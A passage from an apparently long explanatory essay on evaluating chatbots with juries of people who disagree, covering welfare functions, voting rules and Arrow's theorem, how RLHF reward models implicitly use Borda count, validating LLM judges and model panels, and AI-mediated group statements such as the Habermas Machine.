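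A higher α protects the minority but can leave the majority with a response they like less. Moving from A to B lowers four jurors' scores by three points each, 12 in total, and raises the other two jurors' scores by nine points combined. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the reason for the low scores. There is a stronger case for overruling four people to spare two others a humiliating reply than to spare them a dull one.

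The average has a different weakness, which is that a few extreme scores can decide the result. Sorensen and colleagues call this fanatical influence. C has the highest average only because jurors 5 and 6 gave it 10. If each had given it 9, its average would be 6.33 and A would win. A maximum score limits how much each juror can change the average, but jurors who know their scores will be averaged can still exaggerate.

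*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives a simple example. Three people's honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person gives it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to their honest score of 3. The median is 6 either way. More generally, nobody can bring the median closer to their own honest score by lying.

The median is a good defence against exaggeration, but it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects. In the six-juror example, the medians are 9 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so A wins, as it does under majority vote. A benchmark's makers can reduce one motive for exaggerating without changing the scoring rule by hiding which system wrote each reply, as the evaluation for *DARC* did. Jurors then can't deliberately favour a company, though they can still exaggerate because they care about the subject.

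If replies are ranked by their lowest score, one juror can veto any reply. Suppose juror 6 gives B a 1 instead of a 6. B's lowest score drops to 1 and C wins, even if juror 6 clicked the wrong button. This problem gets worse as the jury grows, because it becomes more likely that every reply will get a 1 from somebody, and then all the replies tie.

A moderate α avoids that problem. If 99 jurors give a reply 6 and one gives it 1, the lowest score is 1, but the combined score at α = 2 is 5.71. If ten of the 100 give it 1, the combined score falls to 4. One person therefore has little effect, but a small group has a substantial one. The makers could get a similar result by averaging the lowest tenth of the scores, or ten scores on a jury of 100.

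### Values that cannot be traded off

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes commensurability, meaning that people's satisfactions can be measured against one another and exchanged at some rate. Many philosophers who believe there are several basic values deny that such a rate exists. If a reply mocks something sacred to one juror and makes five others laugh, these philosophers would say that no amount of laughter equals the offence, and that averaging the jurors' scores is a mistake whatever α is.

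One way to avoid trade-offs is to rank one response above another only if it is a Pareto improvement for the jurors. But none of the three responses in the example is a Pareto improvement on another, so this test cannot rank them. The chatbot still has to give a response, and its designers have to accept that some people will be less satisfied than others.

This shows that a choice is unavoidable, but not that the numbers measure what matters. Using the lowest score avoids adding one person's satisfaction to another's, but still requires comparing them. The makers could also set limits before calculating scores, such as excluding replies that violate someone's rights, but they would then have to agree on what those rights are. The objection is a good reason to publish the jurors' separate scores alongside the combined one.

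### Voting with rankings

Because jurors use the same scale differently, the makers could ask them only to rank the replies and then combine the rankings with a voting rule. The makers would not need to compare one person's 5 with another's, but they would still have to choose the rule.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example in which 23 people rank three options, here called P, Q and R.

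| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is R with six, and passes those votes to each person's next choice. P then beats Q by 12 to 11.
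- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head contests. A majority prefers P to Q, a majority prefers Q to R, and a majority prefers R to P, so the results form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest result, P's 12–11 win over Q, which leaves Q on top.

Near-duplicate options can also split the vote. In the same paper's example, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the group treats the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so a benchmark that counts first choices could penalise an answer for appearing several times among the candidates.

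### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property that people would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
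- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all five. Majority voting satisfies them when there are two options, and it also works with more if people's preferences follow certain patterns. In the six-juror example, the replies fit on a line from A through B to C, and everyone prefers replies closer to their favourite, so majority voting produces the consistent ranking A, B, C.

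The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* considers relaxing one condition, for instance by tolerating some inconsistency in ties while still banning cycles of strict preference. But every rule this allows either has a dictator or gives each member of some group a veto. Most familiar voting rules instead give up independence, and *Social Choice Theory* shows what can then happen under Borda count. Fifteen people rank four options, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One person then changes their ranking but still prefers x to z. Now x wins by 52 to 51, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and z. This also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly, since that person can get x instead of z by misreporting their ranking.

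Without independence, adding a new model to a leaderboard can change the order of two old ones. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes this instability in methods that combine models' ranks across several tasks. A leaderboard's makers could limit the problem by keeping the set of models fixed, but most leaderboards exist to compare new models with old ones.

The theorem doesn't rule out jury scoring, because it concerns rankings and jurors can give scores. As *Welfarist Control Design* explains, Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's limitation changes once some comparisons between people are allowed. Averaging comparable scores meets all five conditions, once they are restated for scores. Each reply's average depends only on what jurors think of that reply, so adding a fourth reply can't change how A ranks against C. But the scores have to be comparable across jurors. If each juror's scale could be stretched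 at will, as in the halving example, the average wouldn't determine a winner. Benchmark makers therefore have to accept either the weaknesses of voting rules or an assumption about comparability that they can't fully check.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers who never chose a welfare function may be using a voting rule without knowing it. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show people two responses and ask which is better. They use everyone's answers to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

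Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

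The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier to turn differences in score into predicted win rates. Fitting the model adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Responses that win more often on average therefore get higher scores, which ranks them in the same order as Borda count.

In the six-juror example, A beats each of the other replies 67% of the time. B beats A 33% of the time and C 67% of the time. The average win rates are therefore 67% for A, 50% for B and 33% for C, and the fitted scores are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. The reward model ranks C last, even though C had the highest average satisfaction. It ranks A first, although two of the jurors gave A their lowest scores.

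The comparisons record which reply people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, is valuable to poorer students and a slight nuisance to richer ones. Suppose 80% of users are richer and lose one point each from seeing it, while the other 20% gain eight each. The average user gains 0.8 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor the reply without the information, so the reward model learns to score that reply higher.

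Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count is the same as averaging each person's percentile for a response (the share of responses that person likes less), if ties are handled consistently. Because percentiles have a maximum, a person can raise a response's score only so far, however much that person needs the response. They point out that this limit can be useful as well as harmful, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

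Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by average satisfaction if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every response and meet some mild conditions. The same-pattern assumption may be reasonable when people mostly make random mistakes, but it fails for contested items, where one response may please everybody moderately and another may divide them sharply. In general, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average satisfaction.

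Small changes in the process can change the hidden rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that many developers first replace people's answers about each pair of responses with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. The survey also describes a proof that some simple reward models can rank one response above another even when every rater preferred the other. Such a model has too few adjustable parameters to fit all the comparisons, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit others better.

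Developers could instead collect more information from each person. As an earlier section explained, one comparison per person can't support a more egalitarian rule, but the same survey reports that two can be enough under certain assumptions. Researchers could then work out the mix of preferences in the population and apply any welfare function to it. Recording who made each comparison is therefore worthwhile even if nobody gives a numerical score.

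### Predicted jurors that choose the reply

A developer can also replace the hidden rule with an open vote each time a chatbot answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggested this in 2024. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, turned the idea into a working pipeline with three stages:

1. The system learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many people's comparisons, plus a set of weights for each person. The weights and the shared functions together make up that person's juror function.
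2. A language model writes several candidate replies. Each predicted juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
3. When society's values change, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The system learns their weights but keeps the shared functions, so adding jurors is cheap.

Freedman tested the pipeline with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Each reply had a rating from −2 to 2 on each concern. One answer to "Should blasphemy be punishable by law?" called for harsh punishment and was rated −1 for care, 1 for proportionality, 1 for authority, 2 for purity and 0 for the rest. With the average weights of a 16th-century traditionalist, its score is

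0.5 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 + 1.2 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3.9

With those of a 21st-century progressive, it is

1.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −2.6

A negative score like this wouldn't work in Sorensen and colleagues' formula, but it isn't a problem in Freedman's method because jurors submit only rankings. Doubling all of a juror's weights would double every score without changing the ranking, so the vote doesn't depend on how each juror uses a scale, but it also doesn't record how strongly they feel.

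Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-duplicate replies don't change its result. She compares it with Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality, which counts only first choices. She ran each vote with 200 randomly drawn juries of 30. For each question, the table identifies by number which of the ten candidate replies won most often.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
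|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four rules chose the same reply in seven of the nine votes by juries from a single century, but in only one of the three votes by juries drawn from all three centuries. When the mixed jury voted on gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century favourite, probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did and so concentrated their first choices on one reply. Borda count and Copeland's rule, which also use lower rankings, chose the 20th-century favourite.

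The draw of jurors mattered too. On marriage, the most common instant-runoff winner won with only 41% of the mixed juries.

The experiment shows that the voting rule can decide the outcome when a jury is divided, but not how often this would happen with real people. Freedman set the simulated jurors' typical weights by hand and tested only three questions, all chosen because they were likely to divide jurors from different centuries. After 20 comparisons per juror, the system correctly predicted the simulated jurors' preferences for 86% to 91% of pairs. But those jurors actually judged replies by the six concerns, while real people's judgments may not fit any small set of functions as closely.

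Freedman also calculates how out of date a jury can become. If a population's values shift by at most δ per period, and the jury has equal numbers of people recruited in each of the last ω periods, including the earlier recruits adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With five periods, that is 2δ. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger, which reduces random error, but also makes it more out of date.

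Each juror's ranking is explicit, so an outsider could check which jurors supported the winning reply and whether another voting rule would have changed the result. But the jurors can only choose from the replies that the language model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that these replies often all share the same outlook, and when they do, no voting rule can select a reply with a different one.

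## Testing automated judges against people who disagree

Language models now do much of the rating that benchmark makers used to pay people to do. A model judge doesn't represent any particular juror, so it can't serve on a jury. But it is cheap enough to score every reply from every new model, so evaluators need to know whose judgments its ratings match.

### How evaluators approve a judge

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual test in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Evaluators approve an automated judge if it matches the gold labels for a set of items often enough.

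This is a reasonable test when people agree. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) concerns whether two database entries describe the same thing. Its two human raters had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90, so their average is a sensible target, and three judges' scores correlated with it at 0.86 to 0.92. But when people disagree about an item, a judge can give a rating that many of them share and still be marked wrong for not matching the gold label.

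Comparing the judge with individual people avoids this problem. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people checked 90 responses, and two people checked each one. The judge's agreement with a person was 0.71 after correcting for chance, within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for one of these raters, although 90 responses is a small sample. The raters were checking responses against a written rule, so the result is only weak evidence about questions on which people hold different values.

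A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan tested one judge against the two panels mentioned earlier, one of experts and one of crowd workers, whose scores for the same news summaries barely correlated with each other. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The gap remained when the judge was replaced with a version 64 times larger. The usual correction for noisy ratings doesn't reveal the problem, because each panel's averages are reliable. An evaluator who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which group of people the judge was tested against.

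### Forcing a choice between acceptable answers

The form that raters fill in can also make gold labels misleading. Suppose 100 people label the reply about picking the lock on one's own front door. Forty think "harmless" is the only reasonable label, 30 think "harmful" is, and 30 would accept either. If the form makes everyone pick one label and the last 30 all pick "harmless", the vote is 70 to 30. If people can tick every label they find reasonable, 70 tick "harmless" and 60 tick "harmful".

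Now suppose a model judge, asked many times, would tick each label exactly as often as the people do, but when it has to pick one, it picks "harmful" whenever both seem acceptable. It then answers "harmful" 60% of the time and usually fails when scored against the gold label, while a judge that calls everything harmless passes.

Guerdan and colleagues call the two kinds of form "forced choice" and "response set". They prove that even if nobody makes mistakes, forced choices alone can't show which labels people would have accepted unless the form has a separate option, such as "maybe", for people who would accept either. They set out several ways to summarise people's answers, each with its own measures for evaluating a judge.

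| What the evaluator keeps | Lock-picking reply | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| The most common forced choice | Harmless | How often the judge picks the same label |
| The share choosing each label | 70% harmless, 30% harmful | Distance between the judge's shares and people's |
| Every label that at least half accept | Both | How often the judge's pick is an accepted label |
| The share accepting each label | 70% harmless, 60% harmful | Average squared error in the judge's shares |

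The choice of measure can change which judge ranks highest. Guerdan and colleagues prove that unless one measure always rises when another does, there are possible judges and ratings for which the two give opposite rankings.

They also ran simulations to see which judges would make the same filtering decisions as people. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the measure. With a "maybe" option added to the form, one rating per item worked about as well as three on the original. Careless mistakes by raters usually mattered less than forced choices, because the mistakes affect the comparison with every judge in much the same way.

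The paper's best-known result is that the usual test can select a judge 34% worse than the alternatives. It comes from a case study in which five judges rated comments for toxicity. The dataset contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would still have accepted that label. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept the label, then calculated how often each judge made the same decision.

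| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual test selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row. At 30%, that model scores 29 percentage points below Mistral Small, or about 34% lower. But up to 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the right choice, and one of the alternative measures selects Mistral Small, which is much worse.

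Mistral Small's scores suggest that it flagged nearly every comment, since its decisions go from almost always wrong to always right as more comments count as toxic. It would be a poor filter unless people are that willing to accept the label. Guerdan and colleagues defend the 30% assumption by pointing out that the two judges closest to human ratings had rates of 32% and 44%. But the other three judges had rates of 4% to 11%, and none of these figures comes from people.

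The case study is therefore better evidence that which judge wins depends on something nobody measured than that any particular judge is 34% worse. The assumption also affects estimates of how often a model is toxic, since raising the assumed share from 0% to 5% doubled the number of comments counted as toxic.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges selected by the usual test performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The evidence is broader, but 31% is the largest difference, not a typical one.

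### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

An automated judge's agreement score is hard to interpret unless you know how well a person would have done. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* compares judges with people on three software benchmarks, using the judge that performed best in each original study.

| Task | Items | Raters per item | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
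| Rating descriptions of code changes | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Rating the readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

Earlier studies often compared how well the judge agreed with the merged label to how well people agreed with one another. This favours the judge, because a merged label contains less random error than a single person's rating.

Suppose each rating is an item's real quality plus an independent error, and both have a variance of 1. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.5. The average of six people's ratings has an error variance of only 1/6, so a judge exactly as error-prone as one person would correlate with that average at

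1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.65

The judge appears to beat people by 0.65 to 0.50, although it is no better than any of them.

The remedy is to hold out one rater, merge the others' ratings, and measure how well the held-out rater agrees with the merged rating. The researchers repeat this for every rater and combine the comparisons into one human baseline. In the example above, a person would score about 0.65 against the other five, about the same as the judge.

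On code readability, Mistral Large's agreement with the merged label was 0.28, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while held-out people scored 0.40. With only 124 items, that difference is not statistically significant. People's agreement with one another was 0.23, so the judge seems to be ahead if its score is compared with that figure instead.

Across the three benchmarks, the researchers made nine such comparisons, one for each rating criterion, with Java and Python summaries counted separately. The judges fell below the human baseline in all nine, by 0.03 to 0.30. The researchers also compared the judge with each rater directly, without merging ratings. People were again ahead in all nine, and clearly ahead in eight.

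Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. Each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. All three agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on whether a description captured what had changed in the code (0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.41), but less on whether it explained why (0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75). The researchers reused the prompts that had worked best in the original studies, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage.

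### Why judges can look better than people on contested items

The held-out comparison is still biased against people if evaluators look only at contested items. They usually select those items because the raters disagreed on them, then use the same ratings to measure how well people perform, so people are bound to score poorly.

Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, so it counts as contested. The ratings of 1 and 5 are each three points from the median of the other two ratings, and the rating of 3 matches it, so the average gap is two points. A fourth person who is just as erratic, and equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5, would be 2, 0 or 2 points from the original three ratings' median of 3, an average of 1.33. The fourth person looks better than the others only because their own rating played no part in selecting the summary.

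A model judge has the same advantage as the newcomer. On code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out human baseline by 0.43 in both programming languages. To test whether this lead was real, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to choose the contested summaries. The person came out ahead of those two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. So a lead of this size isn't evidence that the model judges disputed summaries better than people do.

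With six raters, the researchers could use a cleaner control. They used three people's ratings to decide which descriptions of code changes were contested, and the other three people's ratings for the comparison. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three.

GPT-4 originally scored 0.63 against the merged label on whether a contested description explained the reason for a change, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. Using held-out people cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and splitting the panel cut it to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a statistically significant lead of 0.07 in one comparison with individual raters, so the evidence doesn't rule out a slight advantage on this criterion.

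Selecting items can also make a judge look worse than it should. If evaluators pick items on which everyone agreed, the human baseline is perfect by construction. When the researchers left out one rater and picked those items using only the other five, the left-out rater's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on what had changed and to 0.76 on why. GPT-4 still scored significantly below both figures, so selection explains only part of its shortfall on the clearer items.

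*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how much a model judge's performance can change with the level of agreement among human raters. Professional writers created dialogues, and language models wrote alternative next lines. Five people rated each line on how closely it matched the writer's version in content and style, and on whether it was a reasonable continuation. The researchers then checked how often a model judge gave the score most common among the five raters.

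| Raters who chose the winning score | Judge answering yes or no | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Only about a quarter of the items had full agreement, so an evaluator who tested the judge on clear cases alone would greatly overestimate how well it does on the rest. But some of the drop is unavoidable. If 60% of a population would answer yes to a question, a random group of five has a "yes" majority only 68% of the time. Even a judge that always gave the population's majority answer would disagree with the majority in almost a third of such groups. The table doesn't compare the judge with a held-out person, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from the judge's errors.

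*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement, a single score for a judge on which random scoring gets 0 and human agreement gets 1. An item counts for more if people's ratings are much closer to one another than a random scorer's would be to theirs. On a five-point scale, people who rate an item 1, 3 and 5 are 2.67 points apart on average. A scorer picking each number equally often would be about 1.73 points from them, so the item gets no weight. This weighting reduces the influence of noise when comparing judges, but it makes the score unsuitable for approving a judge for a jury benchmark, where the items that divide people matter most.

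### Panels of language models

Researchers also use "jury" for a panel of language models that rate the same item. Such a panel can make fewer errors than a single model, but it doesn't represent a population.

The two kinds of jury also treat disagreement differently. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each question has one true answer and estimates each model's reliability, r, from its pattern of agreement with the other models. When a question has two possible answers, a model's vote has the weight ln(r / (1 − r)). The weight is about 1.39 for a reliability of 80%, zero for 50% and about −1.39 for 20%, so a vote from a model with 20% reliability counts as evidence for the other answer.

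That is sensible for exam questions. Nine small models combined this way answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, two percentage points more than the best of them alone. But on a jury of people, it would mistake a consistent minority for unreliable raters, as the data-cleaning methods described earlier do. It could even count a minority member's vote for an answer as evidence against that answer.

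Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, choose a new panel of models for each text. For every available model, a separate program predicts how likely its score is to be close to a gold-standard human score. The models with the highest predicted likelihoods join the panel, and their scores are weighted in proportion to those likelihoods. A model that reflected a minority's view would tend to be left off the panel when the minority disagreed with the gold-standard score.

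Panels can be very effective at finding mistakes. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models look for faulty steps in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each model listed the faults it found, the models debated them, and then a moderator, also a language model, wrote up their conclusions. A judge gets a high score, on a scale from 0 to 100, only if it catches faulty steps and does not flag sound ones.

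A panel of five small and medium-sized open-weight models scored 80.8, and its best member scored 65.4. A panel of larger ones scored 80.2, and its best member scored 69.4. Both panels scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 alone (73.7) but lower than GPT-5.4 (83.9).

The panels did better mainly because one model caught faults that another had missed. Simple majority voting scored roughly 9 to 26 points below debate, since the models rarely flagged exactly the same step. Three copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 82.3, a gain of 13 points over the best single copy. A panel can therefore improve a lot without including different models, let alone different human viewpoints.

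When models vote on a single label, the gain depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the people's majority. The errors of two models correlated at 0.391 on average, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

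9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Adding more models of this kind would barely help, because with an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives a panel of any size the equivalent of at most about 2.6 independent votes.

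Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers, since people disagreed on many of the items. If all nine models gave an answer that 45 of the 100 people had chosen, Kohli would count nine errors. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes, so human disagreement can't be the main explanation.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels for online shops, found a similar lack of independence. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Family made less difference in Kohli's tests, where each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

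Human panels did better on this measure. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models'. However, he drew those labels at random from each item's 100 answers without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't show whether the same people consistently agreed with each other. Anyone building a jury benchmark would need to know that.

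## How jury scoring changes which response is best

Under jury scoring, the best response is the one that a named group of people rates highest under a stated rule, rather than the one that matches a gold label fixed in advance. In Gordon and colleagues' study, about 14% of comments changed labels between toxic and non-toxic when moderators chose their own juries. Whether a jury should have that much influence depends on the request.

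### Four requests

| Request | What a jury should decide | What the benchmark's makers should fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Which accurate reply is clearest and most tactful | The factual answer, which is no |
| Which cleaning products should I never mix, and why? | How much detail a useful warning needs | A ban on instructions for causing serious harm |
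| Should we lower the voting age to 16? | Which reply is best overall | The facts that the reply relies on |
| What should I call my café? | The default style, if the user states no preference | Ordinary limits on abusive content |

Large studies have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, but some members of a representative jury would probably believe there is one. Suppose 80 of 100 jurors score an accurate reply 9 out of 10 and the other 20 score it 1, while everyone gives an evasive reply a 4. The accurate reply has the higher average, but the evasive one wins if replies are ranked by their lowest score or with an inequality aversion of 2. In this case, a rule that protects people with unusual values would protect a false belief. The makers should therefore use a gold label to remove inaccurate and evasive replies before the jury sees any replies.

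Sorensen and colleagues similarly distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds agree with it. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the support of a large part of the population. Relying on agreement is risky for factual questions, since most people can be wrong. Where there is good evidence, benchmark makers should go by that rather than by how many people agree.

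The cleaning question is harder because the same warning protects most readers and could help a few to hurt someone. People can reasonably disagree about how much detail to include, so a jury, perhaps with some experts, is useful. But the possible victims may not be on the jury, and step-by-step instructions for poisoning people would be unjustified however satisfied the jurors were. Sorensen and colleagues allow for top-down restrictions, such as safety rules, on what counts as a reasonable answer. The makers should publish these limits and keep them few, since a long list would leave the jury little to decide.

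Jury scoring is best justified on questions such as what the voting age should be, where people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer. The evaluation's designers still have to tell jurors what to rate, because a response that everyone can accept may be different from one in which everyone finds their own view.

For the café, the owner's opinion matters more than the opinions of any number of strangers. A jury could help developers choose a style for users they know nothing about, but the jury shouldn't overrule someone who has said what they like.

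### Statements written for divided groups

The earlier examples asked which of several existing replies should win. On a question like the voting age, a language model can also write a new reply that more people accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to do this. Their experiments involved 3,211 people in the UK, and each round worked as follows:

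1. Four or five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to re-nationalise the railways.
2. The model read their opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's written opinion.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions and picked a statement, which the group then rated on a seven-point scale.

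The second model is effectively a juror function, though it isn't called one, and the welfare functions belong to the family that Sorensen and colleagues later recommended for juries.

Groups preferred these statements to ones from an untrained version of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. Participants also compared the statements with opinions from others in their group, and their favourite statement beat their favourite opinion 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to please the whole group. In about half the rounds, people started on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of those, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

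Bakker and colleagues tested whether the model was getting these results by writing platitudes that any group would accept. When generating some of the statements, they secretly left out one or two people's opinions. Those people agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the people whose opinions the model had read, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements depended on what the members had written.

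A model's statement can leave out a demand that not everyone shares while keeping several of the reasons for it. In one randomly chosen example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement was that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution.

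In Bakker and colleagues' statistical model, training on well-rated statements raised people's agreement by 0.40, and the final step, choosing among the candidates by predicted agreement, added only 0.12.

They also found no reliable difference between welfare functions. The real average and lowest ratings were about the same whether the model picked statements by the average predicted score or the lowest. Each rule had a different winner in the six-juror example two sections earlier, but those three replies pleased different people. A model writing for five people can often find one statement that does well on both measures. Errors in the predicted scores could also have hidden a difference. The result is therefore weak evidence about large juries, or about requests on which no reply can satisfy everyone.

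### The Habermas Machine and minority views

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues extended this work to 5,734 participants. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system predicts how each group member would rank the candidate statements, then uses those rankings in a simulated election with a voting rule that near-duplicate candidates can't distort. The members themselves then rank the best statements, criticise the winner in private, and vote again on revised versions.

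To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateur mediators, and the comparison did not include the stage in which members criticise and revise a statement. In other experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

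The discussions also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not become less divided, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. The AI may not be essential, because an exploratory analysis found a similar effect when the human mediator's statement won.

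Tessler and colleagues then measured how much the minority influenced each statement. They used a program that turns text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They treated each group statement as a mixture of the majority's and the minority's positions and estimated the weight of each. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

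If the majority's average position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the first statement would be at

0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−1) = 0.42

and the revised statement would be at 0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the revised statements as over-weighting minority viewpoints. That is true by the standard of proportional influence, but under a welfare function with high inequality aversion, a weight of 0.36 might be too low.

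People's own views moved towards the majority, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence over a text and still lose members. The measure records only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could favour neither side and still include none of the minority's reasons. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no more likely to include the minority's view.

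### Notes that both sides find helpful

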